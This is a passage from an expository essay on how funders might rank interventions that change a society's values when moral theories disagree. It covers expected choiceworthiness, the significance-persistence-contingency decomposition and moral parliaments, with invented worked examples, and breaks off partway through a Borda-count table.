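# Ranking interventions that change a society's values under moral uncertainty: expected choiceworthiness, moral parliaments and bargaining

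## What it means to score a change in values when moral theories disagree

A value-shaping intervention is an action meant to improve the future by changing which values people or institutions hold. Examples include the movement to abolish the slave trade, a campaign to persuade people that the suffering of farmed animals matters, and a programme that teaches schoolchildren to argue about ethics. To choose among such projects, funders need to estimate how much good each would do, but people disagree about what counts as good. More concern for animals is a gain on some moral theories and a distraction from human needs on others, so a funder who isn't sure which theory is correct can't rely on just one of them for the estimate.

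Philosophers call this predicament moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that a person must avoid any act with a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Sustained modern work on the problem began with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

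### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

Most doubt about what to do is doubt about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use two medical cases to distinguish this from moral doubt. In the first, adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor called Susan can't tell which of two conditions her patient has. She has three drugs. Two of them would each completely cure one condition but kill a patient who had the other. The third would almost cure either. Susan should give the third, even though she knows that one of the other two would do better.

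In the second case Susan knows every relevant fact. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and splitting it would bring both to 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, giving everything to Anne is worth 50, splitting the vial is worth 49, and giving everything to Charlotte is worth 0. If it counts fully, the values are 50, 98 and 100. Splitting isn't the best option on either view, but both alternatives look reckless.

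Susan has a credence of 0.5 in each view, meaning she gives it a 0.5 probability of being correct. The numbers 50, 49 and 0 are the choiceworthiness of her options on the first view, meaning how strongly that view supports each one.

On many theories, such figures measure choiceworthiness only on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Multiplying all of a theory's figures by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the theory unchanged, so only the ratios between differences are meaningful. To say that a gap of 50 on one theory is as large as a gap of 50 on another is therefore to make a further claim, called an intertheoretic comparison. This comparison is easy in Susan's case because both views agree about how much Anne's welfare matters, but other pairs of theories share much less. Some theories supply no figures at all. Kantians, for example, ask whether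 an act violates the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle, and don't say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons to hold credence in more than one moral theory: ethics is difficult, people who have thought about it equally hard disagree, and experiments show that people are overconfident. In those experiments, people who claim to be 98 percent certain of something are wrong about 30 percent of the time. Extending this result from quiz questions to ethics is an extrapolation, because moral beliefs can't be checked against an answer key, but it would be surprising if ethics were the one subject on which people weren't overconfident. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, among others, reply that moral doubt is real but irrelevant, because what Susan ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts,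 not on her moral beliefs.

### Scoring by difference

A change in values may have effects for centuries, and a great deal of what happens in those centuries would have happened anyway. What needs scoring is therefore a difference. On each theory, an intervention's score is the expected value of the future with the change minus the expected value of the future without it, where expected value means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. For theory *i* and intervention *a*:

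score*ᵢ*(*a*) = EV*ᵢ*(future with *a*) − EV*ᵢ*(future without *a*)

The probabilities in the two expectations are the same for every theory because they come from a funder's single set of beliefs about how likely each future is. Only the value placed on each future varies by theory.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, pictures the subtraction as the area between two curves. The height of a curve at any moment is the value of humanity at that moment, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. What the height measures depends on the moral theory. For a classical utilitarian it is happiness minus suffering; someone else might add knowledge, art or the natural environment, or subtract something for inequality. A permanent, constant improvement of δ*v* per year over a future lasting τ years adds δ*v* × τ, so a modest improvement can be worth a great deal if the future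 is long. Improving humanity's values is one of Ord's examples. If those values might lock in at some stage, improving them beforehand could mean better guidance for millions of years.

The picture requires that value be roughly quantitative and that it can be assigned to particular times and added up. A theory that ranks whole histories by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives doesn't meet the second requirement. Ord acknowledges that his framework covers only value, so it leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. That omission matters for value-shaping interventions because a campaign could spread excellent values by deceiving people, and on many theories the deceit would make the campaign wrong. Expected value and choiceworthiness coincide only if the means are morally unobjectionable or the scores already include a penalty for objectionable means.

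### Significance, persistence and contingency

One subtraction spanning thousands of years is hard to estimate in a single step. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, break it into three factors. Take some feature of the world, such as the prevalence of a particular moral norm, and some event that affects it. Let *T* be how long the feature lasts given the event, and let Δ*T* and Δ*V* be the changes the event makes to the feature's duration and to the total value it contributes. Then:

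- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*, the value per unit of added time
- persistence = *T*, how long the feature lasts
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*, the share of that duration due to the event

The product of persistence, contingency and significance is Δ*V*, because the other terms cancel. In their example, a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would be present in the second and third periods anyway, and the event makes it present in all four. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. The product is 9, the total value the event adds in the first and fourth periods.

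The decomposition is an identity, so it is always true but can't show whether a project is worthwhile. It helps by splitting one hard question into three that call for different evidence. Historians, for instance, may know something about contingency. Ord notes that agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, whereas the phonetic alphabet appeared only once. A campaigner who brings about a change that, like agriculture, tends to arise independently has probably only made it happen sooner.

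The definitions fit best when an event mainly makes a feature last longer. If the event mainly changes how good the feature is while it lasts, a variant from the same paper is more natural. In that variant, significance is *V*/*T*, the average value of the feature per unit time, and contingency is Δ*V*/*V*.

Under uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues use expected values in each factor, so significance is the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration. They warn that this differs from expected significance. The difference can be large enough to reverse the verdict on an intervention. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign introduces a value that would otherwise never appear. The value has a 99 percent chance of lasting ten years and doing 2 units of good a year, and a 1 percent chance of becoming dogma and doing 1 unit of harm a year for a million years.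 Averaging the yearly effects gives +1.97, and multiplying by the expected duration of about 10,010 years gives a total of nearly +20,000. The true expected value is about −9,980. Nearly all the expected time lies in the bad scenario, so a correct figure for significance has to give that scenario nearly all the weight.

### Which factors depend on the theory

For theories that count all times equally, persistence and contingency are roughly questions for a historian or a forecaster, and significance is one for a moral philosopher. For example, a norm against factory farming might last 150 years without a campaign and 200 with one. Its persistence is then 200 years and its contingency is one quarter, whatever one thinks of animals. But each of the 50 added years might be worth +3 on a theory that counts animal welfare fully, and −1 on a theory that counts only human interests, because food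 costs more. The campaign then scores +150 on the first theory and −50 on the second, even though the factual estimates are the same.

Ordinary charity seldom leaves donors unsure whether the result would be good or bad. In the book's opening example, MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She is unsure how strong her duties to strangers are, but she doesn't suspect that protecting the children might be bad. Doubt about whether the result would be good or bad is common with value changes, because the intervention often promotes one side of a moral dispute that the funder is unsure about.

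Theories that agree on whether a change in values is good or bad may still disagree widely about how much it matters. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues for working on how good the future will be if humanity survives, as well as on survival. In one of its essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare several utilitarian views by setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A "common-sense utopia" confined to the solar system scores 0.0001 on a view where value has no upper limit, and 0.8 on views where value levels off. Moving from that utopia to the best feasible future therefore gains almost all of the total value on the first view and a fifth of it on the others. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a funder who expects a decent future by default could value further moral improvement very differently depending on the theory.

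Factual and moral factors can no longer be cleanly separated once a theory treats later times differently from earlier ones. Suppose a theory discounts value at 1 percent a year simply because it comes later. In the farming example, the norm's 200 years then count as about 86 and the 50 years added at the end count as about 9, so contingency falls from one quarter to one tenth. A value that lasts a million years counts for barely more than one that lasts a thousand, since no duration counts as more than 100 years. Building the discount into significance instead gives the same product, provided it is applied only once. On a theory where only people alive today matter, the campaign's extra years add nothing, because those people will all be dead before year 150.

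Some discounting, however, is empirical. A funder may give less weight to the year 3000 because humanity may not exist by then, and that probability should enter the expected-value calculation under every theory in the same way. Pure time preference, which favours earlier value merely because it comes earlier, is a moral claim. Like most moral philosophers, Ord rejects it on the ground that people deserve equal treatment whenever they live. A funder with some credence in pure time preference would still need a separate, shorter persistence figure for that view.

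### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation can fund one of four equally expensive projects or do nothing. It divides its credence among three moral theories. On the total-welfare theory (credence 0.5), the best future contains the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it and whenever they live. On the human-centred theory (0.4), human lives and relationships matter and animals count for little. On the suffering-focused theory (0.1), preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. These credences and all the numbers below are invented.

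| Option | Total-welfare (0.5) | Human-centred (0.4) | Suffering-focused (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread total-welfare values | 10 | −6 | −2 |
| Spread human-centred values | −6 | 10 | −2 |
| Spread suffering-focused values | −4 | −4 | 10 |
| Support open moral reflection | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is a difference in expected value, with significance, persistence and contingency already multiplied together. Doing nothing scores 0 because it is the baseline, not because the future without any project would be neutral in value. The example assumes that every project uses honest persuasion, so that these differences can serve as choiceworthiness. It also assumes that a 10 in one column is as large as a 10 in another. Without that assumption, a whole column could be multiplied by five and still describe its theory accurately, since each theory's own figures have no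 fixed unit, but some methods would then rank the options differently.

It's easy to think of possible reasons for the negative scores. If total-welfare values spread, people may divert resources from human projects to whichever beings yield the most welfare, and may create vast populations in which some lives go very badly. If human-centred values spread, people may neglect animals for as long as those values last. A society that cares most about avoiding suffering may forgo a great many happy lives.

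The first three options are contested value changes, meaning that each is an improvement according to some theories with real credence and a loss according to others. Spreading total-welfare values has 0.5 credence in favour and 0.5 against, spreading human-centred values has 0.4 and 0.6, and spreading suffering-focused values has 0.1 and 0.9. In each case, the only theory in favour is the one whose values the project would spread. The scores of 10 assume that converts wouldn't apply that theory so clumsily that the results are bad by its own standard, though in reality they might.

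Support for open moral reflection means paying for people to examine and argue about their values without steering them towards a chosen answer. Like Susan's split vial, it is second best on all three theories, but Susan gives up almost nothing by splitting, while the foundation gives up at least half of what each theory's top-ranked option offers. Reflection still scores better than doing nothing on every theory, so a foundation that accepts the table has no moral reason to keep its money in the bank. It is much less clear whether the foundation should prefer reflection to a contested change. The three positive scores are also assumptions that need testing, because reflection might lead people away from what is right according to a given theory, and its score on that theory would then be negative.

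The foundation needs a method for choosing an option from the table, and there are several competing ones. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence. A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates debate and vote on the options. Bargaining methods treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and look for a deal that leaves each better off than at the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. The foundation could also follow a single theory, usually the one with the highest credence, and disregard the others.

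## Maximising expected choiceworthiness: treating moral doubt like doubt about facts

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC as the default method for choosing under moral uncertainty. The quantity to be maximised is an option's expected choiceworthiness:

EC(*a*) = *p*₁ × CW₁(*a*) + *p*₂ × CW₂(*a*) + … + *pₙ* × CW*ₙ*(*a*)

Here *pᵢ* is the credence in theory *i*, and CW*ᵢ*(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on that theory. The sum is meaningful only if the theories share a unit. It is hard to say where a common unit could come from, but the foundation assumes one in its table, so we only need to calculate the sum.

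| Option | Total-welfare | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support open moral reflection | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Spread total-welfare values | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 | 0.4 × (−6) = −2.4 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Spread human-centred values | 0.5 × (−6) = −3.0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
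| Spread suffering-focused values | 0.5 × (−4) = −2.0 | 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | −2.6 |

Reflection comes first by a wide margin, and it would still come first if all three of its scores were 40 percent lower. Spreading human-centred values scores 0.8, so MEC ranks it above doing nothing, even though the foundation thinks it would probably make the world worse. The theories that count it as a loss have a combined credence of 0.6, but the possible gain of 10 is much larger than the possible losses of 6 and 2.

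### Jackson cases

Reflection has the highest expected choiceworthiness even though it isn't the top choice on any theory. Philosophers call this a Jackson case, after Frank Jackson, whose example of a doctor choosing between three drugs has the same structure. Susan's choice between Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte is also a Jackson case. MEC matches the intuition that she should split the vial, since splitting it has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient.

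Susan is certain that splitting the vial is slightly wrong, because on each view some other option is better. This is a problem for the philosopher Jacob Ross's suggestion that moral uncertainty is about deciding which theory to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming to do whatever it recommends. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Susan should choose between the options without accepting either theory, and that the right choice may be one she'd never make if she were sure which theory was true.

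Stakes can also matter when there are only two options. Suppose option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong on a theory with 51 percent credence, while A is gravely wrong and B is fine on a theory with 49 percent credence. Choosing A because it is more likely to be right looks reckless. If a slight wrong scores −1 and a grave one −100 (invented figures), A's expected choiceworthiness is −49 and B's is −0.51.

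Critics complain that this sensitivity to stakes makes MEC too demanding. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries who don't give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Even people who reject the argument should give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is allowed, so MEC seems to require giving. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a moral theory's demandingness is a reason to give that theory less credence, and shouldn't be counted again as an objection to MEC. They also argue that giving has a moral downside if Singer is wrong, because people then have reason to spend the money on themselves and their families.

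The verdict therefore depends on the numbers. They take $3,200 as the rough cost of saving a child's life, and judge that a person should pay that much to remove even a one-in-ten chance that a child in front of her will drown. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times, and perhaps less than a hundred times, the stakes if he is wrong. On those figures, someone with 10 percent credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with under 1 percent credence may keep the money. They admit that this estimate is very rough, but it is enough to refute the idea that any credence in a demanding theory, however small, requires a person to give.

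### The argument from analogy

People can be unsure about biology, history or arithmetic, and the standard advice in each case is to weigh the possibilities by their probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality. Mathematical truths, like moral ones, couldn't have been otherwise, yet it makes sense to assign them probabilities. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. So the necessity of moral truths is not a good reason to reject talk of a 40 percent chance that utilitarianism is true. Standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it needs revising to allow such credences, but arithmetic requires that revision whatever one thinks about ethics.

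Their other main example is Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is factual (about what chickens can experience) or moral (about which attributes make something a person). If only factual doubt mattered, it might be worth spending a great deal to find out which kind of doubt she has, which seems bizarre because she'd be no closer to knowing whether chickens are persons. Funders of value change are often in Sophie's position. A foundation that is unsure whether to promote concern for insects may have no idea how much of its doubt is about whether insects feel pain and how much is about whether such pain would matter.

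The analogy is a good argument for treating the two kinds of doubt alike, but it doesn't by itself justify using a plain average. Zhao points out in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that expected-utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, doesn't require anyone to maximise expected moral value. Utility in that theory is a number constructed to represent a person's preferences, and a cautious person's utility can rise more slowly than moral value. Such a person could rationally save 400 people for certain instead of taking a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000. If some caution about risk is right when the doubt is factual, MacAskill and colleagues would build the same caution into MEC.

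### The long-run argument

Zhao has a different argument for ignoring risk. An official who chooses only once between saving 400 people and a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 may well prefer the safe option. But suppose health agencies around the world face a hundred independent choices of this kind. If they always gamble, they will save 50,000 people on average, compared with a certain 40,000 if they never do, and the chance that they save fewer than 40,000 is under 3 percent. The risk of doing worse than the safe option keeps shrinking as the number of choices grows, because the average total grows in proportion to that number, while the typical deviation from the average grows only with the square root of the number.

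The choices don't have to be identical. Zhao uses existing theorems to argue that anyone who isn't extremely averse to risk will prefer a policy of always taking the option with the higher expected value, as long as the series of choices is long enough, the outcomes are independent and no single choice has far higher stakes than the rest. Zhao then argues that people should make each choice as part of the series they prefer, much as someone saving for retirement shouldn't treat each month's spending as a one-off.

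This argument doesn't extend to moral doubt, as Zhao acknowledges, because if the total-welfare theory is mistaken on one occasion, it is mistaken on all of them. A foundation that funded a hundred projects like the spreading of total-welfare values would face the same odds as with one project, but with larger stakes: a 50 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 40 percent chance of doing 600 units of harm and a 10 percent chance of doing 200 units of harm.

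Some factual doubts persist across decisions just as moral doubts do. If insects can't feel pain, every project meant to relieve their pain is wasted, no matter how many a foundation funds. The long-run argument works only if errors average out, and errors about either facts or morality can repeat instead. The analogy between the two kinds of doubt therefore holds, but the long-run argument gives a cautious funder no reason to give up her caution about persistent doubts of either kind. In the worked example, caution wouldn't change the winner, because reflection's scores range only from 3 to 5.

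### Theories that only rank options or speak of permission

A utilitarian can get the figures the formula needs from choices under risk. If saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50 percent chance of saving two, then saving two is twice as good as saving one. Kant's ethics plausibly only ranks acts, with no measure of how much better one is than another, so a funder with any credence in it can't calculate expected choiceworthiness across all her theories.

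When every theory only ranks the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method called the Borda Rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The funder weights these scores by credence and adds them up. Suppose the foundation had only the rankings from its table. Reflection has three options below it and one above it on every theory, so it scores 2. Spreading total-welfare values scores 4, −4 and −3 on the three theories, which, weighted by credence, gives 2.0 − 1.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. Doing nothing scores 0, spreading human-centred values −0.7 and spreading suffering-focused values −1.4.

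Reflection still ranks first, but human-centred values now rank below doing nothing, because the rule uses only rankings and so ignores that a gain of 10 is larger than a loss of 6. For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues don't use it where theories supply figures.

Other theories sort options into permitted and forbidden. MacAskill and colleagues generally treat an option as permitted if no alternative is more choiceworthy. Suppose that, on some common-sense view, the foundation may fund any honest project or none. All five options are then equally choiceworthy on that view, so it adds the same amount to every total and the ranking depends on the other theories. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) gives the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She has high credence in a view on which the choice makes no moral difference,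 but she also finds it plausible that animal welfare matters. She should order the risotto because it is better on the second view and no worse on the first.

Scoring is harder when a theory treats an act as supererogatory, meaning better than the alternatives but not required. Many people think of giving away most of one's income this way. MacAskill and colleagues base the score on what makes the act better. If the only difference is that people who do it deserve praise, it gets the same score as the other permitted options. If there is more reason to do it, they recommend a higher score, even though the alternatives are also permitted. MEC then ranks the options without distinguishing what the foundation must do from what it would merely be good to do.

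### What moral information is worth

Because MEC assigns a numerical value to choices made under moral uncertainty, a funder can also calculate how much reducing that uncertainty before choosing would be worth. This value of moral information is the expected choiceworthiness of learning more and then choosing, minus the expected choiceworthiness of choosing now.

If the foundation could find out for certain which of its three theories is correct, it would fund the project that spreads that theory's values and score 10, whichever theory that was. Choosing now gives an expected score of 4.4, so finding out would add 5.6, which is more than the expected score of any project in the table.

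No research could achieve that. A more realistic possibility is that a year of work by philosophers would move the foundation's credence in the total-welfare theory to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, while the other two theories shared the rest in their present ratio of four to one. The best choice would then be:

- at 0.8, to spread total-welfare values: 0.8 × 10 + 0.16 × (−6) + 0.04 × (−2) = 6.96
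- at 0.2, to spread human-centred values: 0.2 × (−6) + 0.64 × 10 + 0.16 × (−2) = 4.88

The average is 5.92, so the research is worth 1.52. If the good that projects do is proportional to the money spent on them, the foundation could spend about a quarter of its budget on the research and break even.

If the research could have moved the credence only to 0.6 or 0.4, it would have had no value for this decision, because reflection would have remained the best option either way. A contested value change ranks above reflection only if the credence rises above about 0.64 or falls below about 0.26. An interesting moral argument can therefore be useless to a funder if it doesn't shift her credences enough to change what she funds.

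These figures hold only if the foundation's new credences would be justified. People tend to be overconfident, so a foundation that emerged from a year of debate 80 percent sure of a theory might be surer than it should be. The figures also leave out the downside of delay, which could be large if a society's values are about to become hard to change.

### Why one moral issue at a time isn't enough

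MEC seems easy to apply to a single disputed question. Harry, in an example from MacAskill and colleagues, thinks that animals probably don't matter morally. But if they do, eating meat is a serious wrong, while he would lose only a little enjoyment by eating a vegetarian meal, so he should apparently choose the vegetarian meal. Similar reasoning favours giving extra weight to friends and family, to people who are badly off, and to the relief of suffering. In each case, some plausible theories support the extra weight, others support equal weight, and almost none support less.

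In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warns that practical conclusions don't follow so easily, because reasonable people can compare stakes across theories in different ways and because moral issues interact. MacAskill calculates that if a strict vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, it adds up to about $3,200 over 40 years. By a 2016 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell, donating that much would do as much good as saving a life. If Harry would otherwise give the money away, the cost of his diet falls on the poor rather than on him, so what he should eat depends on what he owes to them as well as on the case for sparing animals.

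Interactions between moral questions can turn an apparent improvement in values into a loss. For example, a funder with a credence of 0.5 that animals matter morally might consider a campaign against eating beef from cattle that, on the whole, live good lives. Using invented scores, the campaign is worth +3 if animals matter, because it prevents killing, and −1 if they don't, because food costs more. Its expected choiceworthiness is +1. But the funder may also be unsure whether it is good to bring a being with a good life into existence, a question in population ethics, the study of how to value changes in who exists. If it is good, and animals matter, the campaign might score −5 because it prevents a great many good lives. If the funder's credence that it is good is also 0.5, and the two questions are independent, the expected choiceworthiness becomes 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5)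 = −1.

To avoid this mistake, a funder has to score each project on whole moral outlooks instead of on answers to separate questions. The foundation's three theories are meant to be such outlooks, but they leave out many combinations. For example, someone could hold that only humans matter and that preventing their suffering takes priority over making them happy. If the foundation has more than negligible credence in that combination, it needs to add a column for it to the table.

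### Letting credences vary from one option to the next

A foundation might also want to use different credences for different projects. Judging a project by the total-welfare theory can require forecasts over thousands of years, and the foundation could reduce the theory's weight only for projects where those forecasts look unreliable. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study this practice for AI systems that have to combine several ethical theories. They prove that it can lead to ranking an option above one that every theory prefers.

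In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, has a credence of 0.6 and scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where they exist and calculation otherwise, has a credence of 0.4 and scores the rooms 4 and 3. Both theories favour the left room, so MEC does too, with an expected choiceworthiness of 2.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

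The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on difficult calculation, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories' scores depend on such calculation, so rescaling returns the credences to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism's score can come from a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to about 0.87 and that of act utilitarianism falls to about 0.13. The right room now scores 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61, which is more than the left room's 2.2.

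This can't happen under MEC with a single set of credences, since an option that scores higher on every theory also has a higher weighted average. It can happen when the credences can shift freely for each option and the worse option's score on one theory exceeds the better option's score on another, as 3 exceeds 1 here. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't regard it as a flaw, but they don't claim that anyone ought to adjust credences this way.

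A funder has good reason to use the same credences for every grant application, because her credence is the probability that a theory is correct, and that doesn't change from one application to the next. Szabo and Modgil allow credences to differ between actions because, in their account, a credence can reflect how well a theory can be applied to a particular action.

The mistake is easy to make in an organisation where separate teams assess different projects. A second reflection programme might score 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 on the foundation's three theories, half a point below the original programme on each. A team with credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the second programme 4.1, while a team with credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would give the original 3.8. A director who compared the two totals would fund the second programme, even though it is worse on every theory.

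The scores should account for doubts about a forecast. If the robot can't be sure that insulin will remain scarce, rescuing it saves fewer lives in expectation, which lowers the left room's score on both utilitarian theories. If the scores fall far enough, both theories will favour the patient, and the robot can go to the right room without acting against either.

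## Moral parliaments: giving each theory delegates and letting them vote

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure about morality could act as if the theories they find plausible sat in an internal parliament. He developed the idea with Ord, and his blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom 2009) sketched how it might work. The theories' delegates bargain for one another's support before they vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on the few they care about most, so the person might donate part of his income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

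Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left much undetermined. He listed some of the gaps in a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 attempt by LessWrong forum members to formalise the idea. The model had no rule for setting the agenda, every voting system had known problems, and he wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but could not fully specify what that would rule out.

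### Newberry and Ord's procedure

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, filled some of these gaps. Their parliament works in four steps:

1. **Seats.** Each percentage point of credence gives a theory one delegate, for a parliament of 100.
2. **Motions.** The person convenes the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options, using common sense to decide what goes on the agenda.
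3. **Negotiation.** Delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
4. **Voting.** Each delegate casts one vote per motion under proportional chances voting, a rule that gives each option a probability of winning equal to its share of the votes.

The delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will settle the motion, but the option with the most votes wins. If they knew this, a party with 51 of 100 seats could ignore the other 49. Under a lottery, it would face a 49 percent chance of losing to the other parties' choices, so it has a reason to offer them something. Newberry and Ord don't actually hold the lottery, because it could select an option that almost nobody supports. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the model can stipulate that they don't.

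### The foundation's parliament

In the worked example, the foundation's parliament has 50 total-welfare delegates, 40 human-centred delegates and 10 suffering-focused delegates. Suppose each delegate votes to spread their own theory's values. On the total-welfare theory, the resulting lottery is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−4) = 2.2. The same calculation gives 0.6 on the human-centred theory and −0.8 on the suffering-focused theory.

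| Theory | Delegates | Lottery over favourites | Reflection for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-welfare | 50 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Human-centred | 40 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Suffering-focused | 10 | −0.8 | 3 |

All three parties gain by agreeing to vote for reflection. Other divisions of the votes would also be better for everyone than the lottery, but as long as the total-welfare and human-centred campaigns both have votes, moving an equal number from each to reflection makes all three parties better off. Once no such moves remain, reflection has the most votes.

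The agreement has to be binding. If the other 90 delegates have promised to vote for reflection, the suffering-focused party expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 from voting for its own campaign, more than the 3 it gets by joining in. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose a voting rule that removes this temptation. Each voter submits a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins, and otherwise a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. A suffering-focused delegate who held out would trigger the lottery, which is worth −0.8 to her party. But the rule also lets a single delegate veto any compromise. Newberry and Ord don't say what enforces their delegates' deals, though they could stipulate that delegates keep their promises.

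The delegates' belief that a lottery will decide the vote matters most when one party has a bare majority. Suppose the total-welfare party had 51 seats and the human-centred party 39. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the majority party could fund its own campaign, score 10 and have no reason to settle for reflection, which scores 5. Because the delegates expect a lottery, the majority party expects only about 2.4 without a deal, so it still prefers reflection. It would prefer the lottery only if its credence rose above about 0.68, with the other two parties keeping their present ratio.

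This parliament can choose a different option from MEC. If reflection were half as effective, scoring 2.5, 2 and 1.5 under the three theories, its expected choiceworthiness would be 2.2, and MEC would favour spreading total-welfare values, at 2.4. The delegates would still choose reflection, because it scores above the lottery under all three theories. Newberry and Ord see this willingness to compromise as an advantage. When each of two options is barely acceptable under one of two theories, they think an option that is tolerable under both is often more appropriate. A defender of MEC can reply that if the common scale is right, the compromise gives up expected choiceworthiness.

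But the parliament doesn't need a common scale. If the foundation multiplied all the human-centred scores by five, MEC would switch to spreading human-centred values, which would score 16.8 to reflection's 10.8. The human-centred delegates would compare a lottery worth 3 with a certain 20, instead of 0.6 with 4, and would make the same deal. A theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, so it doesn't gain power if all its scores are enormous.

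Newberry and Ord's test case, Kira's Dinner, is less convincing. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, listed from most to least enjoyable for her. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that vertebrates matter too but clams barely do, 10 percent that all animals matter, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord admit that the case lacks the detail for a formal verdict, but they think the parliament would probably choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it.

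Yet the 40 human-welfare delegates rank curry last, so they prefer any lottery in which another dish might win. The vertebrate delegates also prefer clams to curry. If dinner is the only issue, the other delegates have nothing to offer either group in exchange for its vote. The argument for curry seems to assume that the human-welfare delegates have less to lose than the others, which is the kind of comparison between theories that the parliament is supposed to avoid.

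### Other voting rules

Without negotiation, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. If each of the foundation's delegates votes for their favourite and the option with the most votes wins, the total-welfare campaign wins with 50 votes. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* points out that this rule gives the same answer as following the most probable theory whenever each theory has a different favourite. A majority vote between the total-welfare campaign and reflection would tie 50–50, so moving one seat would decide it.

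Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers its votes to the delegates' next choices. Reflection is nobody's first choice, so it is eliminated at the start. Approval voting lets delegates vote for as many options as they like. If they approve everything that beats doing nothing, reflection gets all 100 votes. If they approve only options worth at least 80 percent of their best possible score, reflection gets none and the total-welfare campaign wins. The 80 percent threshold is the default in software that Rethink Priorities built on the parliamentary idea.

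The Borda count is kinder to second choices. Its usual form gives an option a point for each option ranked below it and half a point for each tie, and it puts the foundation's options in the same order as the version that MacAskill and colleagues use:

| Option | Total-welfare (0.5) | Human-centred (0.4) | Suffering-focused (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support open moral reflection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
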